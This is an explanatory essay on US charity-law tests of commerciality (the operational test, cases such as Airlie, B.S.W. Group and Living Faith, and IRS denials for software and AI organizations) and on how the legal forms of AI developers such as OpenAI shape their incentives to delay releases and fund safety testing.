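# Legal tests of commerciality for nonprofit and hybrid AI developers, and what they show about safety incentives

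## Charities, capped-profit companies and public benefit corporations

In United States charity law, commerciality is the degree to which an organization that claims to be a charity behaves like a business. Charities are allowed to sell things, charge fees and finish the year with money left over, so courts and tax officials have developed several tests to distinguish them from businesses that only claim to be charities. The tests cover how an organization operates, who may use its research, what tax it owes on side income, who controls the ventures it runs with investors, and what it receives when its assets move into a company.

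Most of the precedents concern conference centers, publishers, hospitals, universities and health insurers. They matter for artificial intelligence because OpenAI started as a charity, and a charity still controls it. That charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the largest in the US by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

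In theory, legal form also affects safety. A developer that owes its investors a return has a reason to release a model early and skip an expensive test. A charity may not have that reason, depending on rules that lawmakers wrote long before they considered AI.

### What tax exemption gives and what it demands

Nonprofit status and tax exemption come from different bodies of law. An organization usually becomes a nonprofit by incorporating under a state statute. To be exempt from federal income tax, it must also meet the conditions in the Internal Revenue Code and, in some cases, file an application (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides whether an organization qualifies and can later withdraw the exemption. Each state's attorney general enforces the state's charity law and can go to court over how a charity uses its assets.

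Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts organizations from federal income tax if they exist and operate for charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes. Such a charity pays no income tax on what it earns from its mission, and its donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Income from a regular business that has too little to do with the mission can still be taxable, which Mooney, in *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs*, gives as one reason why charities put such businesses into separate companies. The deduction is probably more valuable than the exemption to a laboratory that spends more than it earns, because the laboratory has no profit to tax but does need gifts, and the deduction makes each gift cheaper for the donor.

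In return, the charity accepts limits set out in the IRS's *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations*. Its charter must state an exempt purpose, and it must pursue that purpose in practice, a requirement known as the operational test. It may not serve private interests, and none of its earnings may go to insiders. It must also stay out of election campaigns and keep lobbying to a minor part of its work.

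The central restriction on a nonprofit is that it may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, named this the nondistribution constraint. The surplus must stay in the organization and serve its purposes, though reasonable pay for work and a reasonable return to lenders are allowed. The constraint does not limit the size of the surplus. Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, observes that if enormous profits were a problem in themselves, Harvard could not be a charity.

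An IRS technical guide distinguishes two federal tax rules against private gain. The first bans inurement, the payment of a charity's earnings to an insider, in any amount. A charity doing AI research would break this rule by paying its director a tenth of each year's surplus. If an insider receives more than a service was worth, the IRS can impose an excise tax on the insider and on the managers who agreed to the deal. The second rule limits private benefit, an advantage that a charity's activities give to private parties outside the group it exists to serve. The same charity would confer a private benefit if it chose projects that mainly helped one chip manufacturer, even if no insider gained. An incidental amount is harmless, since almost any useful activity helps somebody's business, but more than that endangers the charity's tax exemption.

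### Why a seller would give up the right to profit

Henry Hansmann, a lawyer and economist, offered the best-known explanation of the constraint in a 1980 article and restated it in 1981. He treats a donation as a purchase, so a person who gives to the aid organization CARE is buying food for somebody else. Hansmann imagines a profit-seeking rival to CARE that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The donor never meets the children and cannot easily find out whether the milk arrived, so the firm's owners could send less, or none, and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers could cheat too, but they have less reason to because they are not allowed to keep the savings. Donors who understand this will prefer the nonprofit.

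Hansmann uses the term "contract failure" for situations in which ordinary contracts do not give buyers an adequate way to check what they have bought. It arises in nursing homes and hospitals, where patients are often poor judges of their own care. It also arises with public goods, which cost little more to provide to many people than to one and are hard to withhold from anyone. Scientific research is one of his examples. Someone who gives a thousand dollars to heart research cannot tell whether the gift paid for a thousand dollars' worth of extra research.

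AI safety work fits this description rather well. An outsider can see that a model is fast or fluent, but can hardly see how many dangerous behaviors the developer looked for, or how hard it looked. If a test costs ten million dollars and customers cannot tell whether it was run, a company's owners gain up to ten million dollars by skipping it, while a charity's directors may not keep any of the savings.

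The theory faces two serious objections. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofits or foundations control companies selling beer, candy and furniture, whose quality any buyer can judge. Even in Hansmann's own example of colleges, parents can now learn a good deal from rankings and advisers. Hwang and Lund think much of a nonprofit's advantage comes from a shared purpose, which directs and motivates managers and staff and so takes the place of the shareholders who would otherwise watch over them. If they are right, the constraint by itself explains less than Hansmann supposed, and a nonprofit whose people no longer believed in its purpose would lose much of its advantage.

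The other objection is to the theory's logic. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that comparing the nonprofit manager's personal gain from cheating with the for-profit manager's is a methodological mistake. The objection has force, because a manager who stands to gain little may still cheat if she stands to lose even less. The constraint also does not limit other rewards, such as prestige, a bigger organization, or the pleasure of being first, and AI laboratories offer all of these. The constraint therefore seems to remove one motive for cutting quality without adding a motive for taking care.

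### The three forms

A charity has no owners. The nondistribution constraint prevents it from issuing shares that carry both a right to profits and a right to control, so someone other than shareholders must choose its directors. According to Hansmann, members may elect them, named outsiders may appoint them, or the board may pick its own successors. OpenAI was solely a charity from 2015 to 2019. In its founding statement, which Jones quotes, it promised research "unconstrained by the need to generate financial return".

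OpenAI was a capped-profit company from 2019 to 2025, meaning that a charity controlled it and its investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of what they put in. Charities had controlled companies before (Mooney mentions the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser), but the limit on returns was unusual. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) trace the chain of control in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. The charity wholly owned a small company, which was the general partner (the partner with power to manage) in the partnership in which employees and outsiders invested. The small company also managed the operating business below, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors agreed that the mission came before their returns, and the operating agreement advised them to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

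A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. It has ordinary stockholders and no cap on their returns. Jones describes the stockholders as agreeing among themselves to give up an indefinite amount of profit, and is unsure how often they will. OpenAI's business has been a PBC since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the change took effect the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is also a PBC, but Hwang and Lund class it with nonprofit enterprises because its founders gave control to a charitable trust.

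| Form | Who owns it | Who controls it | Who may be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nobody | A board that members elect, outsiders appoint, or the board itself renews | Staff, suppliers and lenders, at reasonable rates; nobody receives a share of profit |
| Capped-profit company | Investors, employees and the charity | The charity's board | Investors and employees up to their caps; the charity receives the excess |
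| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders | A board that stockholders elect, unless the charter gives that power to someone else | Stockholders, without limit, in proportion to their shares |

OpenAI's PBC falls under the exception in the last row. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, draws attention to a special class of stock, Class N, through which the Foundation would keep control of the company's board even if it sold its entire 26%. Profit and control have thus remained in different hands through each of OpenAI's changes of form:

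- December 2015: OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges from its founders.
- 2016: The IRS recognized it as a charity.
- March 2019: OpenAI announced the capped-profit company.
- November 2023: The charity's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days.
- September 2024: Reuters reported a plan to end the charity's control and turn the business into a benefit corporation.
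- May 2025: OpenAI reversed course and said that the nonprofit would stay in control.
- October 28, 2025: OpenAI completed its recapitalization, the change from a capped-profit company to a PBC, as Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced.
- May and June 2026: A jury rejected co-founder Elon Musk's $150 billion suit over the move away from the nonprofit form, which Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported. Three weeks later came AP (2026) with news of OpenAI's preliminary filing for a stock market listing.

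### Four questions about incentives

A safety-relevant incentive is anything that makes a developer gain or lose by delaying a release, paying for safety work, disclosing a risk or stopping. The name of a legal form does not reveal what those gains and losses are. Four questions come closer:

1. Who receives the surplus?
2. Who can replace the decision-makers?
3. Where does the next round of money come from?
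4. Who bears the cost of harm?

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a finished model and loses $300 million in profit during the three months it takes to repair it. In a charity, the loss reduces the research budget but no one's personal wealth. In a capped-profit company, investors who have reached their caps lose nothing, while those still below them lose much as ordinary shareholders would. In a public benefit corporation with OpenAI's ownership stakes at the recapitalization, Microsoft would bear about $81 million of the loss and the Foundation $78 million.

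So the charity that is supposed to restrain the company also loses money if restraint lowers the company's value. The Foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. At the end of that year it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's extract. Its directors may not keep that money for themselves, but nearly everything the Foundation can give away now depends on the company's value. OpenAI also says that the Foundation will receive significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. This gives the Foundation a financial incentive for growth that a charity living on gifts doesn't have. It doesn't simply reward haste, because a disaster in year nine would ruin the stake along with the company.

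A board can have full legal power to replace a company's leaders and still be unable to use it effectively. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Almost all the employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft promptly hired Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Altman returned, and only one of the independent directors who had voted for the dismissal kept a seat. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the protest would have meant more if the employees had not had a financial stake in a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion. The episode is not a clean test of safety incentives, however. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that the dispute was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow its work.

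Since the recapitalization, the Foundation has appointed every director of the company and may replace any of them at any time. However, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, counts eleven Foundation directors, only two of whom do not also sit on the company's board. The second of these, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. If a simple majority of six decides, removing the company's whole board would therefore require at least four Foundation directors to vote themselves off it.

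The need to fund the next stage of work puts pressure on a developer earlier, before anyone proposes a dismissal. Jones argues that OpenAI's early success made it harder to rely on donations. Once its research had shown how profitable the technology might be, people who might have donated invested in its for-profit competitors instead, while each advance cost more than the last. A developer in that position must repeatedly persuade investors. OpenAI expected to lose roughly $5 billion in 2024, according to a newspaper report that Jones cites, and a company with losses of that size has to take seriously what the next investor would think of a delay. Organizations without shareholders can sometimes hold out longer. Hwang and Lund cite a study in which 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year, against about 0.2% of nonprofit ones. This persistence has a drawback for safety, because an organization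 that can survive a long delay can also keep going when it has good reasons to stop.

The choice among the three forms has very little effect on who bears the cost of harm. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer whether the developer is a charity or a PBC, and only liability law, insurance or regulation can make the developer pay. Hansmann's theory explains why people who pay for something they cannot inspect would trust a nonprofit to supply it, but it does not cover these patients, who have paid for nothing and may never have heard of the developer. Donors can try to fund precautions on the patients' behalf, as they buy milk for children they will never meet. Investors may want to do the same, but that is not the purpose of their investment.

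## How courts decide that a charity is really a business

An AI developer that charges for its models and wants to remain a charity must pass the operational test, which is harder than writing a suitable charter. In most of the disputes below, the IRS accepted that the organization's stated purpose was exempt, and the two sides argued about how it operated.

### From "exclusively" to "primarily"

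Section 501(c)(3) exempts organizations that operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but Treasury regulations define the word loosely. An organization qualifies if it engages "primarily" in activities that accomplish exempt purposes and no more than an insubstantial part of its activities serves other purposes. A literal reading of "exclusively" would disqualify a museum that sold umbrellas on rainy days. The U.S. Tax Court judge in *Coaches 101 A NJ Nonprofit v. Commissioner* (2025) repeated that the word does not mean "solely".

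Devoting 40% of its effort to making money would be very risky for a charity, even though the test says "primarily", because of an older Supreme Court rule. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), a Washington business group claimed exemption from Social Security taxes as an educational organization, under a statute with the same "exclusively" wording. The Court found that an important aim of the group, and perhaps its main one, was to promote a business community that was profitable as well as ethical. Under the Court's rule, which courts now apply to section 501(c)(3), one substantial nonexempt purpose destroys the exemption, no matter how many exempt purposes the organization has or how important they are. A medical charity that cured a disease would still not qualify for exemption if running a commercial business was another of its substantial purposes.

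The regulations let a charity run a business, even as a substantial part of its activities, if the business furthers its exempt purpose. Peña and Reid (2001) point out in *A Call for Reform of the Operational Test for Unrelated Commercial Activity* that a university still educates students who pay tuition, and that even a church's tithes resemble payment for services.

Cases are harder when the business is further from the mission. In 2012 testimony to the House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Oversight, the law professor John Colombo described a charity that feeds homeless people from donations. It buys a small factory, sells canned chicken soup through ordinary commercial channels, and plans to spend the profit on a bigger kitchen. By Colombo's reading of the regulations, an official should identify the charitable purpose, decide whether the factory is substantial compared with the charity's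 other activities and, if so, whether it furthers the purpose. The regulations don't define "substantial" or "in furtherance of". If the factory brings in 80% of the revenue but employs a tenth of the staff, an official could call it substantial or not, depending on whether they measure revenue or staff.

### How courts infer a purpose

Charters do not state a commercial purpose, so courts infer one from how an organization operates, a practice known as the commerciality doctrine. In *B.S.W. Group, Inc. v. Comm* (1978), Judge Raum of the U.S. Tax Court wrote that the deciding factor is an activity's purpose, not its nature. For example, selling advice to get rich and selling it to help poor farmers may involve the same work. Raum accepted an organization's way of operating, the "commercial hue" of its activities, and its profits as evidence of purpose.

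The best-known list of factors comes from *Airlie Foundation v. IRS* (2003), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The court wrote that earlier courts had mainly considered whether the organization competed with for-profit businesses, how much service it provided below cost, how it set prices, and whether its financial reserves were reasonable. It also listed advertising and other commercial promotion, and the extent to which the organization received donations.

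The Airlie Foundation, which ran a conference center in Virginia, did well on several of these factors. It hosted about 600 groups a year, of which roughly half were nonprofit or educational and a fifth were government bodies. Its average daily rate in 1999 was almost 20% below that of nearby conference centers. Its pretax margin from 1995 to 1998 was barely 4%, while a commercial center could expect about 20%. It subsidized about 112 of its 651 events in 1999, paying the whole cost of 4.75% of them and part of the cost of another 12.5%. Income from its endowment covered the difference.

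Airlie still lost. About 85% of its operating revenue came from fees, and 30 to 40% of its patrons were private or corporate. It earned substantial income from weddings and other special events, had a commercial website, and had spent more than $270,000 on advertising and promotion in four years. The IRS also relied on an appraisal, attached to Airlie's own application, that compared the center with upscale inns and, for weddings, with local motels and fellowship halls. Judge Sullivan of the District Court accepted that Airlie's fees and subsidies weighed against treating it as commercial, but concluded that its clients, competitors, advertising and weddings were enough to make it so. He didn't say how much weight he gave each factor, so we can't tell whether Airlie would have won without the weddings.

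The burden of proof probably mattered too. An organization that challenges the IRS must show that it qualifies for the exemption, normally using only the administrative record, so one with mixed evidence tends to lose.

### Low prices, small surpluses and even losses

B.S.W. Group lost its case even though it was much less like a business than Airlie. It was formed in 1976 to find consultants for groups working on problems such as rural health, housing and job training. It planned not to advertise or pay its officers, and to charge nonprofit clients at or close to cost. Its first budget showed $18,000 of income and $16,050 of expenses. It wanted to keep the remaining $1,950 as a reserve for contingencies, but the Tax Court counted this as a 10.8% profit and called it "not insubstantial".

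The court also faulted the group for never planning to charge less than cost, for seeking no donations, and for possibly serving some nonprofits without charitable status. It called competition with commercial firms "strong evidence" of a commercial purpose. B.S.W. replied that commercial consultants had shown no interest in this work. That claim troubled the judge, but he could not consider it because it appeared only in the group's brief, not in the record. He ruled against the group with "some reluctance".

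Losing money doesn't prove a charitable purpose either. In *Living Faith, Inc. v. C.I.R* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered two vegetarian restaurants with health food stores in Illinois, run by Seventh-day Adventists, for whom good health has religious meaning. The staff prayed together before opening, customers could pick up free religious books, and the organization gave free meals to the public once a month. But it priced its buffets at about three times the wholesale cost of the food, a common formula in the trade, and sold groceries at the prices its wholesalers recommended. It had operating losses of $52,632 in its first reported year and $33,515 in its second, and donations more than covered both. The Tax Court found a substantial commercial purpose, and the appeals court affirmed.

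According to Peña and Reid, the appeals court suggested that Living Faith could have shown how a meal there differed from a meal at another vegetarian restaurant, but they doubt that anyone could know in advance what evidence would have been enough. When the IRS relied on the case in a later ruling, it listed a lack of charitable contributions among the decisive factors, according to *Nonprofit Publishing and a Defense of the Commerciality Doctrine*, an essay by a nonprofit tax lawyer. This is odd because Living Faith's accounts recorded donations of $101,063 in the first year and $46,227 in the second.

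*Coaches 101* was a much easier case. The organization, a New Jersey nonprofit, advertised shoes honoring a comic character its founder had created, at $189 a pair plus a $25 auction registration fee. Its foundation's stated "main goal" was to raise close to $1 million by selling products. Only the founder's relatives could sit on its board, and an agreement entitled him to a share of the profits. In its defense, it offered only a vague claim to have helped with a children's event and a handful of recommendation letters for high school students. The Tax Court ruled against it because of its commercial activities and, separately, because its earnings went to an insider. The decision adds little to the doctrine, but it confirms that the court was still using the 1978 inquiry in October 2025.

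### The publisher that kept its exemption

A charity can sometimes grow and make a profit without losing its tax exemption. One example is *Presbyterian and Reformed Publishing Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1984), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit about a religious publisher that one family had run from its kitchen table for decades. The publisher had been exempt since 1939 and had never made a surplus before 1969. Then the books of one author, Jay Adams, became popular. Gross profits rose from just over $20,000 in 1969 to more than $300,000 in 1979, and the company hired paid staff and built a warehouse and office. The IRS revoked the exemption in 1980. The Tax Court agreed, citing the soaring profits, prices that produced comfortable margins, and the company's dealings with a commercial publisher.

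The appeals judges reversed the decision. They doubted that any small charity could grow under the Tax Court's approach without losing its exemption, and they asked instead what the organization's purpose was and who benefited from its activity. On purpose, they went back to the debates of 1909, when the senator who sponsored the exemption explained that he had in mind a very large Methodist printing house that necessarily made a profit. What mattered was how the publisher used its increased business. As for who benefited, nobody was getting rich, since the best-paid member of the family earned $15,350 in 1979.

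The publisher's cash reserves were the harder question. The Third Circuit agreed that a large, unexplained reserve can be evidence of a commercial purpose, but the publisher had told the IRS as early as March 1974 that it was saving for a building, and by 1978 it had finished one for $263,000. No regulation covered reserves in charities, so the judges borrowed from the rules for companies that hoard earnings to help their shareholders avoid tax. Those rules let a company accumulate money for future needs if it has "specific, definite, and feasible plans" for the money and will use it within a reasonable time.

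### A mess, or a useful vagueness

That decision is hard to reconcile with the others. Colombo (2002), in *Commercial activity and charitable tax exemption*, calls the law "largely a mess" and cites two virtually identical religious publishers, one of which won in the Third Circuit while the other lost in the Claims Court. He attributes the mess to the lack of clear rules about when commercial activity endangers an exemption. A charity that reads the regulations may conclude that a related business is safe at any size, and then lose in a court that never considers whether the business is related.

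Peña and Reid call the commerciality inquiry a "smell test" and object to how it treats price and competition. They say that a charity looks like a business if it charges the market price, but is faulted for taking customers from businesses if it charges less. The Federation Pharmacy sold prescription drugs to elderly people at a discount, and in 1979 the Tax Court decided that this "smack[ed] more of commercialism than of charity". Only a price below cost might have changed the outcome. Peña and Reid would drop competition from the inquiry, because unrelated business income tax already deals with unfair competition, and would count profits only from activities unrelated to the mission.

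In his testimony, Colombo also proposed a narrower rule for revoking the exemption. A charity would lose it over a side business only if the business was unrelated to its mission and did not substantially fund its charitable work, a pattern he calls "empire building". He treats organizations whose commercial activity is also their charitable activity, such as the religious publishers, as a separate problem. For them, he said, the government should decide what counts as charity in the first place. An AI laboratory that sells access to its models to spread the benefits of AI would be in this group.

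*Nonprofit Publishing and a Defense of the Commerciality Doctrine* concedes that the doctrine is vague, but argues that it is fair to ask charities to do something different from what a firm would do in exchange for their tax benefits. The essay discusses a for-profit publishing company that turned itself into a nonprofit and applied for tax exemption after a spiritual teacher's death. The nonprofit paid royalties to the teacher's estate and spent its own money improving works that the estate owned. The IRS refused the exemption, and the essay argues that educational content alone should not have been enough to win it. The essay also calls for the IRS to apply the doctrine more often, to expensive universities and to hospitals whose patients are in debt.

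This is a good argument for requiring charities to differ from businesses, but it doesn't show that the courts' factors measure the right differences. The factors capture some differences, such as giving free meals or avoiding advertisements, but not others, such as spending money to reduce a danger that customers will never notice.

### Scoring a nonprofit AI laboratory

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory takes in $100 million a year, $90 million from selling access to its models and $10 million from gifts that pay for published research. Providing the access costs $86.4 million, so the margin is 4%, the same as Airlie's. The laboratory charges 15% less than commercial developers, gives schools free access amounting to 5% of all use, and spends $2 million a year on advertising. It also holds $290 million, enough for three years of spending, most of it from a founding gift. Assume that selling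 access is not in itself scientific or educational work, so a court must infer the purpose.

The laboratory then finishes a new model and holds it back for six months of safety testing, which costs $5 million. Some customers leave for competitors with newer models, which reduces that year's access revenue by $15 million. The access business goes from a surplus of $3.6 million to a loss of $16.4 million.

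| Factor | Before the delay | Likely reading | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Sells against commercial developers | Commercial | No change |
| Below-cost service | Free access for schools, 5% of use | Mostly commercial; Airlie subsidized 17% of its events | No change |
| Pricing | 15% below competitors, but above cost | Mixed | Same prices, but a loss for the year |
| Reserves | $290 million, three years of spending | Commercial unless there is a plan for the money | About $274 million, or 2.8 years |
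| Advertising | $2 million a year | Commercial | No change |
| Donations | 10% of revenue | Mostly commercial | 12% of revenue |

The laboratory would probably lose its exemption either way. The delay cost it $20 million, more than five years' surplus, but the only visible sign is one bad year in the accounts. Living Faith had two bad years and still lost its case. If the laboratory had released the model immediately, without testing, its scores would be the same as in the middle columns. The factors describe an organization's dealings with its customers, competitors and donors, and the people whom testing protects may be none of these.

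The laboratory does have one promising argument, because courts must consider all the circumstances and are not limited to the listed factors. In the publisher's case, the Tax Court reasoned that if a charity's management decisions copy those of commercial enterprises, at least one of its purposes is probably commercial. The Third Circuit thought this was the proper way to frame the inquiry. By the same logic, a laboratory that delays a model when its commercial competitors would not has departed from commercial practice, and a court could give that some weight. Commercial developers also delay models to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment, though, so the delay alone would prove little. The laboratory would need records from the time showing what it feared, what the delay cost, and that its directors knew the cost when they chose to delay. B.S.W. Group may have had a good answer about competition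 and lost because it put that answer in the wrong document.

Even a sympathetic court would rule too late to affect the decision. Airlie applied for its exemption in August 1999, and the court ruled in September 2003. A dispute that long would last about eight times as long as the six-month delay. The penalty, which Peña and Reid call "extreme", is also all or nothing, so a judge cannot take away part of an exemption because a charity skipped a test.

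### Money for a delay, and access for everyone

A cautious laboratory may score worse than a careless one on two of the factors. A developer that wants to be able to stop needs money to cover its costs while it isn't selling anything, and a large reserve can look like a business's retained profit. In B.S.W. Group, the court counted a $1,950 contingency fund as evidence that the organization was commercial.

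The publisher's case suggests that a laboratory could protect such a fund if its directors adopted a written plan before they needed it. The plan might commit the laboratory to spending up to $20 million over six months on repairs and lost revenue if a model fails a named test, and require the directors to review the amount every year. That is about as specific as a plan for a warehouse, although the publisher knew that it would build and the laboratory would not know whether it would ever have to stop. The full $290 million is harder to defend, because it would pay for fourteen such delays. The laboratory would really be holding it so that it could close its business for three years if the technology turned out to be too dangerous. Under the rule that the Third Circuit borrowed, a company can't justify savings for needs that are "uncertain or vague", or for a plan it has postponed indefinitely,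 and both objections could be raised against a fund for an emergency that may never come. Neither case settles the matter, since B.S.W.'s fund was tiny and the publisher was saving for a building.

The factors also favor cheap, wide access, whether or not it is safe. The IRS's *When Are Commercial-Type Activities a Substantial Nonexempt Purpose*, a podcast script, compares two invented charities that sell used laptops. One charges low-income students according to their means and relies mostly on donations, and it passes even though it competes with businesses. The other sells to anyone on the internet at the market price, advertises heavily and pays its board members from its reserves, and it fails. This is sensible for laptops, because a student with a cheap laptop rarely endangers anyone else.

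Suppose a laboratory learns that its new model gives real help to people who want to break into a water utility's computers. Giving the model away to everyone would count in the laboratory's favor under the commerciality test, because it would be providing a service below cost with little need for advertising. Selling it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked would look more like a business, because it would earn fees from a restricted product. The lawyer who defends the doctrine writes that scarcity creates value for a market seller and is "the opposite of what an educational organization should want". That is good advice for a publisher of spiritual books, but this laboratory would be restricting access to prevent harm.

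A laboratory that restricts access to its model can still look charitable if it gives the model to suitable users for free. Serving clients who were not charities counted against both Airlie and B.S.W. Group. A laboratory that offered its model free to a hundred universities and public-interest groups, after checking each one, would do well on the tests of clientele and below-cost service while keeping the model from most people who might misuse it. But it would earn nothing from the model and would have to fund the next one some other way.

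Apart from the commerciality factors, a charity can lose its exemption if its activities are illegal or violate fundamental public policy. The Supreme Court established the public-policy limit in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). A laboratory that knowingly helped criminals would presumably violate that limit, but one that lawfully released a poorly tested model probably would not.

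## When AI research and software count as charitable

The commerciality cases pose the greatest risk to a charity that has to explain why it sells things. A laboratory whose research is itself charitable is in a better position, because it can argue that its business furthers an exempt purpose. Science is an exempt purpose, but the IRS is harder to convince than most people that AI research counts as science. Since about 2012 it has denied exemption to a series of software organizations, and in 2024 to one that ran AI competitions, partly because it saw their work as ordinary product development.

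### What makes research scientific and public

A Treasury regulation on scientific charities appears in the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2012). *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965), a published IRS opinion on how the law applies to one set of facts, reduces the regulation to two tests. The organization must do research that furthers a scientific purpose, and the research must be in the public interest.

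The regulation does not define "scientific", but it excludes the kind of work that companies do in the normal course of business, such as the ordinary testing of products and the design or construction of equipment. Applied research can qualify as easily as basic research.

Research is in the public interest if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulas, are available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
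- The research is for a federal, state or local government.
- The research aims to benefit the public. The regulation gives four examples: research that helps to educate university students, research whose findings appear in a form open to the interested public, the search for a cure for a disease, and research that helps an area attract or keep industry. In all four, a paying sponsor may own the patents.

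Publication is therefore good evidence of public interest, but not the only kind.

A stricter rule applies to the organization as a whole, which cannot qualify as scientific if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial part of the patents, copyrights, processes and formulas from its research without making them available to the public. Access apparently doesn't have to be free, so a charity that licensed a process to every applicant for the same fee would seem to comply. A charity may also license a process to a single company if the public can't practicably benefit any other way, as might happen with a drug that no manufacturer would develop without exclusive rights.

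### A competition for AI programmers

In 2024 the IRS denied charitable exemption to an organization that ran free AI competitions. Ezel's *AI competition organization denied charitable exemption* (2024) reproduces the denial letter, which doesn't name the organization because the IRS removes names before releasing these letters. Teams wrote AI agents, here programs that choose moves in a game, and the agents played against one another. The organization published the game's code for anyone to use and planned to offer some tutorials and live discussions of the leading teams' strategies.

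Companies were involved in almost everything else. The founder had earlier run the same competitions through a for-profit company. A commercial platform for data scientists hosted the competitions, one of its employees sat on the applicant's board, and its parent company contributed most of the prize money. The applicant's main income was sponsorship from companies that wanted to use AI and hire people who understood it. These sponsors often offered interviews to the top competitors.

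The IRS concluded that the competitions served the private interests of the sponsors and participants. It also found that they were not charitable, because the general public, unlike the poor, is not a charitable class, and not primarily educational, because the applicant offered no formal training. The IRS thought the scientific work the applicant did or funded was the routine design and testing that any commercial software company does. It compared this to "science for the sake of business", a phrase from a 1950 court decision about a company that developed oil-refining processes, and wrote that the work benefited the whole for-profit AI industry.

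The letter's strongest finding is the one about sponsors. Universities also let companies recruit on campus, but they don't usually depend on recruiters' payments. The reasoning about science is weaker. The IRS wrote that the public could not get the code from the competitions, although by its own account each team chose an open-source license for its code. The IRS also counted the competitions' openness against the applicant, because they did not serve a charitable class if anyone could enter.

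Law360's *AI Software Organization's Tax Exemption Application Denied* reports the same outcome for an organization that offered both commercial and noncommercial AI software.

### Free software for anyone

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. According to *IRS Continues to Close Open-Source Software Out of Tax-Exempt Universe*, by the lawyer Gniady, the IRS approved several open-source organizations in the 1990s and in 2003 recognized the Mozilla Foundation as a charity that develops free, open-source internet applications. The IRS's view of software changed between Mozilla's approval and the later denials, while the regulation on scientific research has stayed the same since 1961.

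Ezel's *Open source software organization denied charitable exemption* (2025) contains a letter, released in July 2025, in which the IRS denied an exemption to an applicant that planned to write software mainly for schools, nonprofits and government bodies, run workshops, and certify good practice. The IRS accepted that some of this might be charitable or educational. But anyone could use the software for any purpose, and the IRS treated providing it as a substantial nonexempt purpose, which defeats an exemption under the Supreme Court's *Better Business Bureau* rule. The applicant also hoped to hire its founder's company to support its platform, which the IRS counted as inurement.

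In February 2026 the IRS released another letter denying tax exemption, this time to a group that wrote patches to add or remove features in mobile apps. Its central sentence, as reprinted in GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026), is nearly identical to the one in the July letter. The IRS did not consider in either letter whether the work was scientific.

It did so in the denial it released in December 2025, which is the hardest of the series to defend. The applicant studied internet censorship and was developing software to help people in censored countries set up proxy servers, which relay traffic around a government's blocks (IRS, 2025). It did not charge for the software or for basic support. The IRS answered that this was routine software development and that publishing the code did not change that. It relied partly on a ruling that refused exemption to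 an organization that paid for the development of new industrial machinery (IRS, 1965). However, that organization kept all the rights to the machines, while this applicant let anybody use its code.

The IRS also considered whether the software might be a public work, like a park. In 1970 it had exempted a group that cleaned up a lake the public used for recreation. It distinguished software from the lake because software is not a physical facility, governments don't ordinarily provide it, and private persons can take it for their own purposes. The applicant also kept the copyright. The possible uses that troubled the IRS included business, recreation, lobbying and election campaigns, but it did not discuss dangerous uses.

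These letters carry little legal weight, because by statute nobody may cite them as precedent and each one settles only the applicant's own case. But they are consistent with one another. In a 2023 letter, covered in Ezel's *Exemption denied for commercial software development and private benefit* (2023), the IRS applied much of the same reasoning to a foundation that supported an open-source platform and whose main contributor openly expected economic benefits from its gift. That foundation, the competition organizer and the July 2025 applicant did not protest within the 30-day deadline and so also lost the right to ask a court for a ruling, which means no judge has reviewed the IRS's reasoning in their cases.

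### What the courts accepted from research institutes

Judges have tested similar reasoning against contract research institutes, nonprofits that do research for fees, and the IRS mostly lost. In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, a Kansas City institute sued for a refund of $461,958 in tax. About 75% of its projects were for governments. The IRS had taxed the income from about 1,218 others, nearly all of the institute's work for private sponsors from 1962 to 1970, as unrelated business income. One project was the design of a machine for removing buns from their pans. The sponsors owned the resulting reports.

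The government argued that research for one company is in the public interest only if the results are generally available to the other affected businesses in the area. Judge Sachs rejected this because the regulation lists encouraging local industry and publishing findings as separate examples of research in the public interest, and the first example would be pointless if it also had to meet the condition for the second. He also believed the institute's witnesses, who testified that the Midwest benefited when a sponsor used the results, not when the institute published them.

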